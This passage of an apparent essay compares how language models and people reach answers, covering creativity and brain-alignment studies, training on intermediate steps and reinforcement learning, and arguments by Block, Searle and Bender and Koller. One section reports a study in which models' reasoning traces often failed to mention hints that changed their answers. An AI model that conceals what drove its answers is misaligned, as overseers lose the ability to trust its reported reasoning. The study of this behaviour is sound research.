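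Some people were persistent, exploring a few categories in depth, while others were flexible and switched categories often. Both groups got similar creativity scores. The models as a group covered much of the human range, but individual models leaned towards one approach, and the same model could be persistent in one task and flexible in the other. More flexible models got higher creativity scores.

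So a model can match a person's pattern of jumps between ideas even though jumping and originality are linked differently in models and people. Comparing jumps gives more detail than comparing total scores, but it still covers only the ideas on the list. A person may have considered and rejected several others between "doorstop" and "paperweight". The method also relies on a program to measure how similar ideas are, and the models tested are now old.

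### What a match with brain activity can show

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's activations to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people who were scanned while playing a version of the spaceship task. They fitted the predictions on part of the data and tested them on the rest. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. In a second test, which used scans of people reading short sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and barely reached statistical significance when the researchers pooled all the layers.

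This suggests that training on choices made some information in the network more like the information in people's brains, but it doesn't show that the network uses this information the way people do. Da Pelo and colleagues used a procedure that never read a model's internal activations and still report a high similarity to the same brain data. Their method differs too much from the original to refute it, but their result suggests that the structure of the task can produce a good match without a shared mechanism.

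Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, applied a related method to creativity. They used scans from 170 people who had thought of original uses for objects and, as a control, of the objects' ordinary properties. For each person, they tabulated how much brain activity differed between every pair of objects. They then made the same kind of table from a model's activations and compared the two. The tables would tend to agree if, for example, "kite" and "umbrella" produced similar activity in both the brain and the model, while "kite" and "brick" produced different activity in both.

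Before the models began to answer, larger models' activations matched activity in a brain network associated with creativity more closely (size and match correlated at 0.55), and so did those of models that produced more original uses (0.52). Neither relationship appeared for the control task or for a brain network mainly involved in movement. But both correlations depended on how the researchers summarised the activations across words, and both weakened once the models had written their answers. In most comparisons, the overall match was about as strong for ordinary properties as for creative uses, so much of it probably reflects what the objects are.

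The researchers then split the brain scans by how creative people's answers were and compared them with versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had different post-training. After the models had responded, the ordinary assistant version matched the brain activity behind both the more and the less creative answers. A version trained to produce creative writing matched only the activity behind the more creative answers. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its match with the activity behind the more creative answers was negative, meaning that objects with similar brain activity tended to have dissimilar representations in the model.

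Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that training for problems with one correct answer may reduce a model's ability to produce varied ideas. Their evidence is preliminary. Two other models trained on the same creativity data by simpler methods didn't show the selective pattern. In the Qwen family, models trained on reasoning or mathematics matched the activity behind the less creative answers, while the reasoning-trained Llama showed a somewhat different pattern. The "more creative" group included every answer rated at least 2 out of 5. The activations also came from everything a model wrote, including its reasoning up to a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the results may partly reflect the kind of text each model produces.

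Even a perfect match of this kind would not show that two systems take the same steps. Someone who finds square numbers by multiplying and someone who finds them by adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, could both represent 16 as closer to 9 than to 100, and their tables of these similarities could be identical. Such a comparison can show that two systems draw the same distinctions, and a poor match can be evidence that they don't. To compare steps, researchers would need to know when each piece of information appears and what happens when they alter it.

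Researchers can disturb some of the processes behind people's answers. Da Pelo and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the spaceship task in which overloading people's working memory made them plan less and repeat rewarded choices more. To reproduce this shift for the same reason, a model would need a limited memory that both planning and the extra load used. Centaur can recall 256 digits, so it probably doesn't have such a limited memory.

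### Explaining a judgement and thinking aloud

People and models can also describe how they reached an answer. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to design problems, such as helping people with learning impairments to retain information. The raters scored each solution's originality, explained the score in a sentence or two, and then rated how uncommon, how remote from everyday ideas and how clever the solution was. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same.

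The models' originality scores matched those of an earlier expert panel more closely than the people's did, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 compared with 0.44. When the researchers supplied three rated examples, the models' correlations rose to about 0.75 and the people's barely changed. But the models tended to give an idea similar marks for every quality, whereas a person might rate it clever but common. With examples, the correlations between the models' originality ratings and their other ratings rose as high as 0.99, while the people's were between 0.45 and 0.67 with or without examples.

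Some of this difference could be noise, since inconsistent ratings weaken correlations and dozens of people are likely to be less consistent than one model. The models' explanations were also more uniform. People wrote things like "I think" and drew on their own experience, while the models usually gave a structured analysis. GPT-4o mini linked originality more closely to rarity and remoteness than to cleverness, but on one measure Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse, so that pattern isn't a general difference between people and models.

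Both groups explained their originality scores after giving them, so the explanations could not have helped to produce the scores. They may have been plausible stories, like those of the shoppers who left out the position of the stockings when explaining their choices, or like Claude's account of carrying the one. The pattern of ratings is better evidence of how both groups made their judgements than the reasons they gave.

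Thinking aloud avoids part of this problem because people speak while they work. Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 54 records of people thinking aloud with more than 170,000 reasoning traces from models. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking progress and working backwards from a goal, and noted the order in which the elements appeared.

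People did more abstract and conceptual thinking, while the models more often listed surface details and worked straight through a problem. The models were especially likely to do this on loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas, where successful reasoning traces tended to use a wider range of approaches. Two traces could differ in these ways and still reach the same answer, so a test of accuracy alone would not detect the difference.

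The human sample is small, and speech and written traces are different kinds of record, both incomplete. The differences may also partly reflect which steps models use by default. When Kargupta and colleagues gave models an outline based on the structure of successful traces, some did much better on complex problems. Those models could already carry out steps that they did not use without the outline.

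## What changes when the intermediate steps are trained too?

If models do badly at some tasks because finished text leaves out the steps behind it, putting the steps back should help. Researchers have tested this by training models on computer-generated steps, on edits people made while writing, and on thoughts that a model guessed from the finished text. Others supply no steps and let a model find its own by trial and feedback.

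### Odd or even

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Here is a string of six bits with the running answer under each one:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

With the running answer, each step depends only on the previous answer and the new bit. Without it, the final answer depends on all six bits at once. This is hard for gradient training, which makes many small changes that each lower the loss a little. A network that uses only five of the six bits does no better than guessing, so training has no partial success to build on.

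*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) analyses this task for transformers, the type of network in most current language models. It derives an upper limit on the network's error. This limit grows exponentially with the length of the string when the network answers directly, but only linearly when it writes out the steps. A high upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself is high. The firmer negative results are for a harder version of the task, in which the learner also has to work out which bits count.

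In that version, which Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, use for their main example, the input is d random bits and only half of them count. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible halves, each defining its own rule. Any two of these rules give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. As a result, the average correction that training makes hardly depends on which rule is the right one. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, quote a theorem that makes this precise:

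variance of the gradient ≤ G² / N

Here N is the number of possible rules, G is a limit on the size of the gradient, and the variance measures how much the gradient differs from one rule to another. For 32 bits, the typical difference is at most about 1/24,500 of G. For 64 bits, it is less than a billionth of G, so a tiny error in calculating the gradient would hide it.

Wies and colleagues supply the missing steps by grouping the bits that count into pairs. If those bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the first pair is odd and the second is even, and an odd and an even number add up to an odd one. The training text gives the input, then the answer for each pair, then for each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. Their theorem says:

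- With these steps, a simple network can reach any error rate ε above zero, and the number of updates it needs grows only as a power of d and 1/ε.
- Without them, the error rate stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d.

The positive half assumes a very wide recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, and that every supplied step is correct. The negative half assumes that each update uses all the data. Wies and colleagues say in a footnote that this half fails for training on a few examples at a time, which can learn parity from specially chosen starting weights. With ordinary starting weights, the task still seems hard to learn without the intermediate answers. A standard transformer failed to learn the 32-bit version in more than two million training steps without them, but learned it easily with them.

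After training, the model has to build on its own steps, so mistakes can accumulate. But the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. Sixteen counted bits take 15 steps, so if the model gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, it gets the final answer wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Wies and colleagues also prove a much more general result. A network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in a time that grows as a power of the input's length, provided the calculation is laid out as a circuit of simple logic gates and the network sees the output of every gate during training. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient method to learn from the answers alone.

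Kim and Suzuki obtain a stronger result for a transformer with one layer. If training supplies the true steps, a single update is enough, given somewhat more than d² examples. The network starts with a fixed component that can compute the parity of two bits, so it only has to learn which two earlier entries to combine. In their experiments with 64 bits, of which 32 counted, a model trained only on final answers stayed at chance. Another model was scored on every step but had to build on its own earlier steps. It improved at the steps but never at the final answer. Adding a check that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones were informative solved this problem.

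The answers alone contained enough information to identify the rule, but gradient training could not learn it from them. Kim and Suzuki mention that ordinary algebra can solve parity by treating each example as an equation, and that the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to d. Their model had 100,000 examples of 64 bits each, far more than this method needs.

A model may also need written steps only temporarily. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with several layers can learn this kind of parity from written steps, gradually absorb those steps into its hidden layers, and then give the answer directly. Testing only the finished network would not reveal the written steps that made the learning possible.

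The theorems suggest that models may learn tasks with many dependent steps poorly from finished text alone. Wies and colleagues cite some evidence for this beyond parity, from an experiment in which written calculations raised a language model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35% to over 99%. But the steps in all these studies are small, correct and complete, and a writer's drafts are usually none of these.

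### Training on edits and keystrokes

Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles and editors' short comments on what they changed. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with three billion weights on about five million of these edits. Given a passage and some relevant documents, PEER writes a plan, such as "fix grammar errors", and then a new version of the passage. It can repeat these steps as often as needed.

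On six editing tasks, PEER averaged 42.0 on a scale that gives credit for adding, deleting and keeping the right words. The best comparison model from the same family scored 24.1, which is a weak baseline because copying the input unchanged scored 28.9. InstructGPT, a model almost 60 times larger than PEER that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 39.4.

Schick and colleagues also had PEER write introductions to Wikipedia articles from scratch, and compared it with a model trained on the same data to write each passage in one go. When PEER made its own plans, its introductions overlapped slightly less with the real ones (37.7 compared with 38.4) but were more faithful to the source documents (40.6 compared with 38.7). It did better on both measures when people gave it three plans, even though the plans were only to create the page and then, twice, to add more information. Training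 on edits taught PEER to edit well, but it gained little from revising its own work without human plans.

Part of the reason may be that, to avoid vandalism, the researchers removed every edit that somebody later reversed. This must also have removed many honest attempts that didn't work, and such attempts are what Newman and Benson-Tilsen say is missing from text.

Keystroke records keep such attempts. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to record ten computer science graduate students over four months as they wrote five papers. It contains about 62,000 small edits, each labelled with one of 15 intentions, such as generating ideas, producing text or improving clarity. More than half of the writing sessions involved at least three intentions.

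Le and colleagues tested whether models could predict a writer's next intention from the text so far. On a scale from 0 to 1, a small language model called BERT improved from 0.04 to 0.64 after training on the records. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.41 without such training. Since 57% of all the edits were labelled "text production", always guessing that label would score about 0.42 on a test set with the same mix. GPT-5 therefore did no better than always guessing the most common label, while BERT had learned something about the order in which these students worked.

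A model can learn this order without learning to write well. Le and colleagues trained a version of Llama with eight billion weights on the records, then had it revise four abstracts 100 times each. Its moves between planning, writing and revising were more like people's, and it used an average of 9.75 different intentions, compared with 6.75 for the original Llama. But all three human judges preferred the original's text for fluency and coherence. The trained model also carried out its own intentions less often, in about 16 of the 100 rounds, compared with 38 for the original.

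This is a small test of a small model, with training data from only ten students. The records also miss any planning the students did on paper or in conversation. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't expect too much from records of behaviour. A good writer deletes a sentence because she has noticed something wrong with it, but a model that has learned only when writers tend to delete things will delete sentences at plausible moments, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

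The third study, *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024), constructs the intermediate steps from finished programs instead of recording them. The procedure deletes a random line from a program, uses a standard error-checking tool to find any other lines that no longer make sense, and deletes those too. It repeats this until nothing is left. Reversing the deletions gives a series of insertions that build the program without introducing new errors at any stage.

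In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of models for the same number of steps, one on whole programs and the other on the same programs as sequences of edits. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, training on edits raised the share solved at the first attempt from 9.1% to 12.8% for the smallest model and from 11.3% to 13.4% for a slightly larger one. The margins of error are around two points. On a second set of problems, the shares rose from 11.5% to 13.6% and from 15.5% to 19.4%. Four larger models gained between one and four points on average, depending on the test. The edit-trained models also wrote more varied programs, so their advantage was larger when models had many attempts at each problem.

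The order of the edits mattered. When Piterbarg and colleagues chose the deletions at random, without the error-checking tool, the two small models solved about 30% fewer HumanEval problems than with the checked edits. But no programmer had written the code in either order. The edits contain no bugs, corrections or changes of mind, because the method can only insert lines that remain in the finished program. Intermediate steps can therefore help a model even if they are unrelated to how the author worked.

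### Guessing the thought behind a text

Records of how texts were written are scarce, so several teams have tried to reconstruct the process from finished text. One version of PEER is trained to undo edits, so it can break any text into a series of invented drafts. Training on these drafts improved PEER's editing in areas where no edit history was available, such as questions about gardening.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, go further and have a model invent the thoughts between the words. After each token of a web page, the model generates several short passages of reasoning. Training then compares how well each one helps it to predict the text that really follows:

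reward = log p(next words | this thought) − log (average p over all the thoughts)

If the next words have a probability of 0.02 after one thought and 0.01 on average, the reward is about 0.69, and training makes thoughts like that one more likely. The web page is the only source of feedback. Zelikman and colleagues applied this to Mistral 7B, a base model, then tested the model on questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. The thoughts helped most with words that were hard to predict.

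These thoughts are based only on the text so far, whereas a reader who knows the ending can often make a better guess. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) gives the example of a novel whose surprising twist may lead readers to suspect that the author planned it from the start. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) used this kind of hindsight in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, passages from mathematical web pages and asked it to fill in the background knowledge and reasoning behind each one. They then trained TinyLlama, a much smaller model, on the pages with these thoughts added. The table shows its accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Zelikman and colleagues used.

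| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages of the same kind, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The original pages, paraphrased with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The second row shows that the thoughts helped more than a much larger supply of finished text. The third row is a fairer comparison, since GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases. Much of the improvement over the original pages may come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. The remaining advantage seems to come from keeping the thoughts separate from the text they explain, because it mostly disappeared when Ruan and colleagues mixed the two.

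They also tested whether a model could improve by writing its own thoughts. The model generates four candidate thoughts for each passage, and the procedure favours those that are simple and make the passage more probable. It then trains a new model on the results and repeats the process. Performance improved for at least three rounds, although the first model needed some thoughts from GPT-4o-mini to get started.

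The thoughts GPT-4o-mini supplied were tidy derivations and definitions, which are useful to a student but are probably not what went through the author's mind. The selection rules have the same bias. They reward a thought for making the finished text easier to predict, so an idea that the author tried and dropped without a trace gets no reward. These methods can fill in the steps that connect one sentence to the next, but nothing in them rewards reconstructing the author's search for ideas.

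Later work has applied the idea to more text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports better results from the same data in training runs of up to 100 billion tokens. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model inserts thoughts during the middle stage of training. In *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the planning and debugging behind about 300,000 software projects. They had a language model act out the development of each project, deciding which file to write first, reading the files it depended on, and then writing the next. A second procedure kept changes to the model's reasoning that made the real code more predictable.

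Zeng and colleagues found small gains in tests of how well a model handles long documents. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, a model trained on the reconstructed projects scored 84.4 on one test, compared with 83.2 for a model trained on the raw code. At twice that length, the scores were 61.8 and 61.0, and a model trained on reconstructions without the revised reasoning did worse than the raw-code model, scoring 58.1. They also report improvements in coding and tool use.

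The reconstruction is also cleaner than real programming. The model that acted as the programmer could see the whole finished project, and the procedure replaced its code with the real code. This keeps the records accurate, but they can therefore contain little of the debugging that the method was meant to recover.

### Finding a process by trial and feedback

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a record of the intermediate steps, because the model produces its own attempts, some of which fail. In DeepSeek's experiment, described at the start, the model's average score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning traces became much longer, and it increasingly stopped to re-examine earlier steps, often after writing "wait". No one had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning.

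However, the base model may have seen such examples earlier. Its training text came from the web, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this included answers generated by OpenAI's models. It is easier to test whether feedback can build a process without such examples on tasks where researchers control everything the model has seen.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple transformer that has to follow a path through a network of points. The transformer can't solve the task without writing intermediate steps, but training rewards only the final answer. The paper proves that the transformer learns to move along the path one point at a time, and that it can then follow longer paths than those it trained on. But this happens only if training includes enough easy problems that need few steps. Without those,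 learning becomes practically impossible, much as DeepSeek's model learns nothing from a question it gets wrong in all 16 attempts.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) finds a similar result for parity. It starts with text in which full worked solutions are rare. When the strings are long, a model trained only to predict this text fails on new strings, but reinforcement learning afterwards quickly makes it succeed. The process was in the text, but too rare for prediction alone to make the model use it reliably. The same may be true of the false starts that people post on the web.

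In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 17 from 2, 5 and 7 with 2 × 5 + 7. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

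Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama a few examples that included checking and backtracking, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked nearly as well, as long as they showed the same habits. Llama also caught up after further training on ordinary mathematical web text that the researchers had selected and rewritten to emphasise these habits. These results are the best evidence for Demski's view that habits of thought are what a model needs from text. They also support part of Benson-Tilsen's argument, because Llama's original training had left it with few of these habits, and it at first gained much less from feedback than Qwen did.

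Text prediction alone can produce some of them. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, also from 2025, researchers at Essential AI inserted mistakes into worked solutions and tested whether models at various stages of their initial training could still reach the right answer. This ability appeared early and grew steadily. An Olmo 2 model with seven billion weights, trained on four trillion tokens, could correct some of the mistakes in all six kinds of task. Recovering from a planted mistake is easier than noticing one's own, but the result still contradicts the idea that a base model can only continue whatever it is given.

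If base models already have these abilities, reinforcement learning may only be making them more reliable. Yue and colleagues argue for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving a problem in k attempts is:

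1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, varying the number of attempts at each problem. The number matters because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better, as expected. With a few hundred, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. The researchers conclude that this training mostly makes solutions that the base model could already produce more likely, and makes some others less likely. Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces, by contrast, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

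One reply is that this test counts a lucky guess as a success. Wen and colleagues (2025) required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, and found that a model trained with reinforcement learning then stayed ahead of its base model on competition problems even with many attempts. Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and the model learned to solve some that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

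I would not put much weight on the distinction between sharpening an ability and adding one. A base model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, so in a trivial sense it could already produce them all. But if a proof's probability is one in a trillion, nobody will ever see it, and training that raises the probability to one in ten has in practice added an ability. Yue and colleagues' result is more informative about the models of early 2025, whose improvements a base model could mostly match within a few hundred attempts, than about the systems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

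### What a reasoning trace leaves out

A reasoning trace may not be the process that finished text leaves out, because reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's rewards a trace for leading to the right answer, whether or not it describes the computation that produced the answer. People's accounts of their own thinking, including what they say while thinking aloud, are incomplete too.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' reasoning traces mention a hint that affected their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Further reinforcement learning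 raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off below 30%.

This resembles the nylon stockings study, in which position influenced shoppers who never mentioned it. But a model can use a hint without writing anything down, so these figures don't show that traces generally contribute little to the answer. On a long calculation, a model may be unable to reach the answer without written steps, and the trace must then contain at least some of the reasoning the model used.

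Some experimental models replace the written trace with lists of numbers that they pass back to themselves. Like written steps, these "thoughts" need testing, because a model may not use the intermediate steps it produces. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that in earlier studies of two such models, removing the thoughts often made little difference to accuracy, and for one of the models, swapping them between questions also made little difference. The paper's proposed design did become less accurate without its thoughts.

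### Missing data or the wrong training?

In the parity experiments, gradient training couldn't find the rule from the answers alone, even though the examples contained enough information to identify it and a network that had found it would have had the lowest possible loss. Zelikman and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a model that already predicted text perfectly would gain nothing from generating thoughts first. For tasks like these, intermediate steps help because they make a solution easier to find, and it doesn't matter much where the steps come from.

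Sometimes the training objective is an obstacle to learning the intermediate steps. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that can solve a problem by several strategies, and adds a variable meant to represent which one it is using. If training only has to match the model's outputs, it can match them perfectly while ignoring the variable. A different objective that focuses on the points where the original model is most uncertain recovered the strategies in a set of controlled tasks. Reinforcement learning changes the objective further, because it no longer rewards a model for matching a text.

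Other parts of the process really are missing from the data, such as an ending a novelist considered for a week and rejected without telling anyone. Only a record made at the time could preserve that ending and her reason for rejecting it.

A model needs a record of the human process only if it has no other way to learn to reject bad results. In mathematics and programming, it can learn from its own mistakes because a program can easily check millions of attempts, so a record of how people found existing proofs matters much less. No program can check a novel this way, so feedback has to come from readers or from another model trained on their judgements. This feedback is slower and vaguer, and mediocre work passes more easily. The lack of recorded process is therefore likely to matter most in the kinds of writing where success is hardest to define.

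## Does a different process rule out understanding?

A student who has memorised the answers to an exam can get full marks without understanding the subject. Another student may understand it well but solve the problems by a method her teacher has never seen. So how someone reaches an answer seems to matter, but an unusual method doesn't by itself rule out understanding. It is harder to say which features of a process matter for understanding.

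### A machine with every conversation in memory

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the example of the memorising student to an extreme. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent is simply having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligent" Block meant able to think or reason at all, not clever.

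English has a finite number of words and people can only type so fast, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite too. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
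2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine gives sensible replies for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any good pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

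Nobody could build this machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), defends tests like Turing's by arguing that no memorising machine could pass them. Block answers this kind of objection by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If something could reply sensibly without thinking, thinking can't just be the capacity to reply sensibly.

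Block's example works as an objection to the definition, but a real machine that converses well for an hour can't be doing it by lookup alone. A language model's weights, for example, could not hold the lookup table this would require.

Block shows that at least one kind of process does not amount to intelligence, however good its replies are, but he rejects the claim that intelligence requires the human process. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and that psychologists then find that their minds work quite differently from ours. Block says that denying their intelligence for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

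Block thinks his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with general principles for learning and solving problems, though he admits he can't say much more about it. He adds in a note that the human origin of its replies is not what makes the machine unintelligent. It would be just as stupid if the same tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident. This is relevant to the common complaint that language models only echo their training text, because by Block's standard, intelligence depends on how much processing goes on between the question and the answer, whoever first wrote the words.

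Another of Block's examples is closer to a language model. A robot contains an accurate theory of how one person's mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, a computer inside it deduces that the person would say "Heraclitus", and the robot gives that answer. Block suggests that the robot isn't thinking, because working out what someone would think is different from thinking it. He concedes that he has only sketched this argument, and it is much less convincing than his first. To predict the person's answer to a new geometry problem, the robot would have to go through the steps of solving it, and it is hard to say why that wouldn't be reasoning, even if the robot feels nothing.

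### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that no amount of processing would be enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the characters the rules tell him to, which are good answers to the questions. The people outside think that someone in the room speaks Chinese, but the man understands neither the questions nor his answers.

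The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion of John Searle's argument from a broad one. The narrow conclusion is that running a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't make it understand. The broad one is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. Either conclusion would apply to every program, so if Searle is right, a language model wouldn't understand language even if it were trained on drafts, keystrokes or recordings of people thinking aloud.

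The main reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, and perhaps the man, the book and the notes together understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this shows only that the man wouldn't notice any understanding his rule-following produced.

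At this point both sides are relying on intuition, which may not be a good guide to such strange cases. Block describes a thought experiment by the philosopher William Lycan, in which you shrink to the size of a molecule and stand inside someone's sensory cortex. You would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they could make up anyone's experience, even though we know that the person is having experiences.

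### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make an argument specifically about learning from text. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, although it has never seen the things they write about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

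The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus can get by with vague praise. But then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus doesn't know what to say. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn that relation.

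In their octopus story, Bender and Koller predict that the octopus could not give useful advice about a bear attack. This prediction has not held up well for language models, since today's chatbots give reasonable advice about bears. But the octopus had overheard only two people chatting, while a language model was trained on text about bear attacks, sticks and weapons. The argument about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, because Bender and Koller can still say that a model that gives good advice about bears has only connected words to other words.

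One reply is that connections between words make up much of what words mean. Łukasz Borchmann defends this view in *Language Models Model Language* (2025), drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write. He argues that to use "justice" correctly, a model needs to master the word's links to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. We understand some expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", even though they don't refer to anything real.

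Mańczak accepted that speakers have to take the meanings of some words as given, just as mathematicians start from axioms, because otherwise definitions would be circular. Bender and Koller's objection is strongest for these basic words. Someone who has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can learn which words go together without finding out which one means "water".

However, a model may learn more from a large enough web of connections than this suggests. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) mentions a study in which probes found latitude and longitude in the activations of Meta's Llama-2. Text alone had given the model enough information to work out roughly where places are. A model could similarly learn from text that orange is between red and yellow, though probably not what orange looks like.

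Another reply, which Borchmann credits to the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, is that the training text already connects words to the world, because the people who wrote it were talking about real things. Someone who has never seen a platypus can still ask a question about platypuses, since other people's use of the word ties it to the animal. Whether a language model's words refer in the same way would then depend on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant way. This reply could explain how a model's words refer to things, but it wouldn't show that the model understands those things, since a person can refer to a platypus while understanding very little about it.

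Borchmann also rejects the human mind as the main standard for judging language models. He thinks we should judge them first as models of text and only then compare them with human thinking. He calls it irrelevant whether a model that uses the word "justice" correctly has human-like understanding, since nobody demands that a calculator understand what 1 + 2 truly means. But we trust calculators because we know that their procedure works for every sum they accept. If a calculator might be looking up answers in an incomplete table, we would care a great deal about how it got them.

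He supports his position with Mańczak's rule that an analysis of language has to be tested by synthesis. Chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make it from them, and engineers have now made fluent text from statistics about text. This shows that such statistics are enough to produce fluent text, but not that people produce it in the same way, just as a list of squares doesn't show whether someone made it by multiplying or by adding odd numbers.

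### Language and thought in the brain

In the human brain, using language and thinking seem to be largely separate. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communicating thoughts and that we don't need it to think. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), Fedorenko writes that a network of areas on the left side of the brain supports language and is distinct from the systems for knowledge and reasoning. Her group also found that the internal representations of language models such as GPT-2 resemble those in the brain when people process language.

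Fluent language is therefore weak evidence of thought. A system could in principle have something like the brain's language network and little else, and we couldn't tell from that resemblance whether it can reason.

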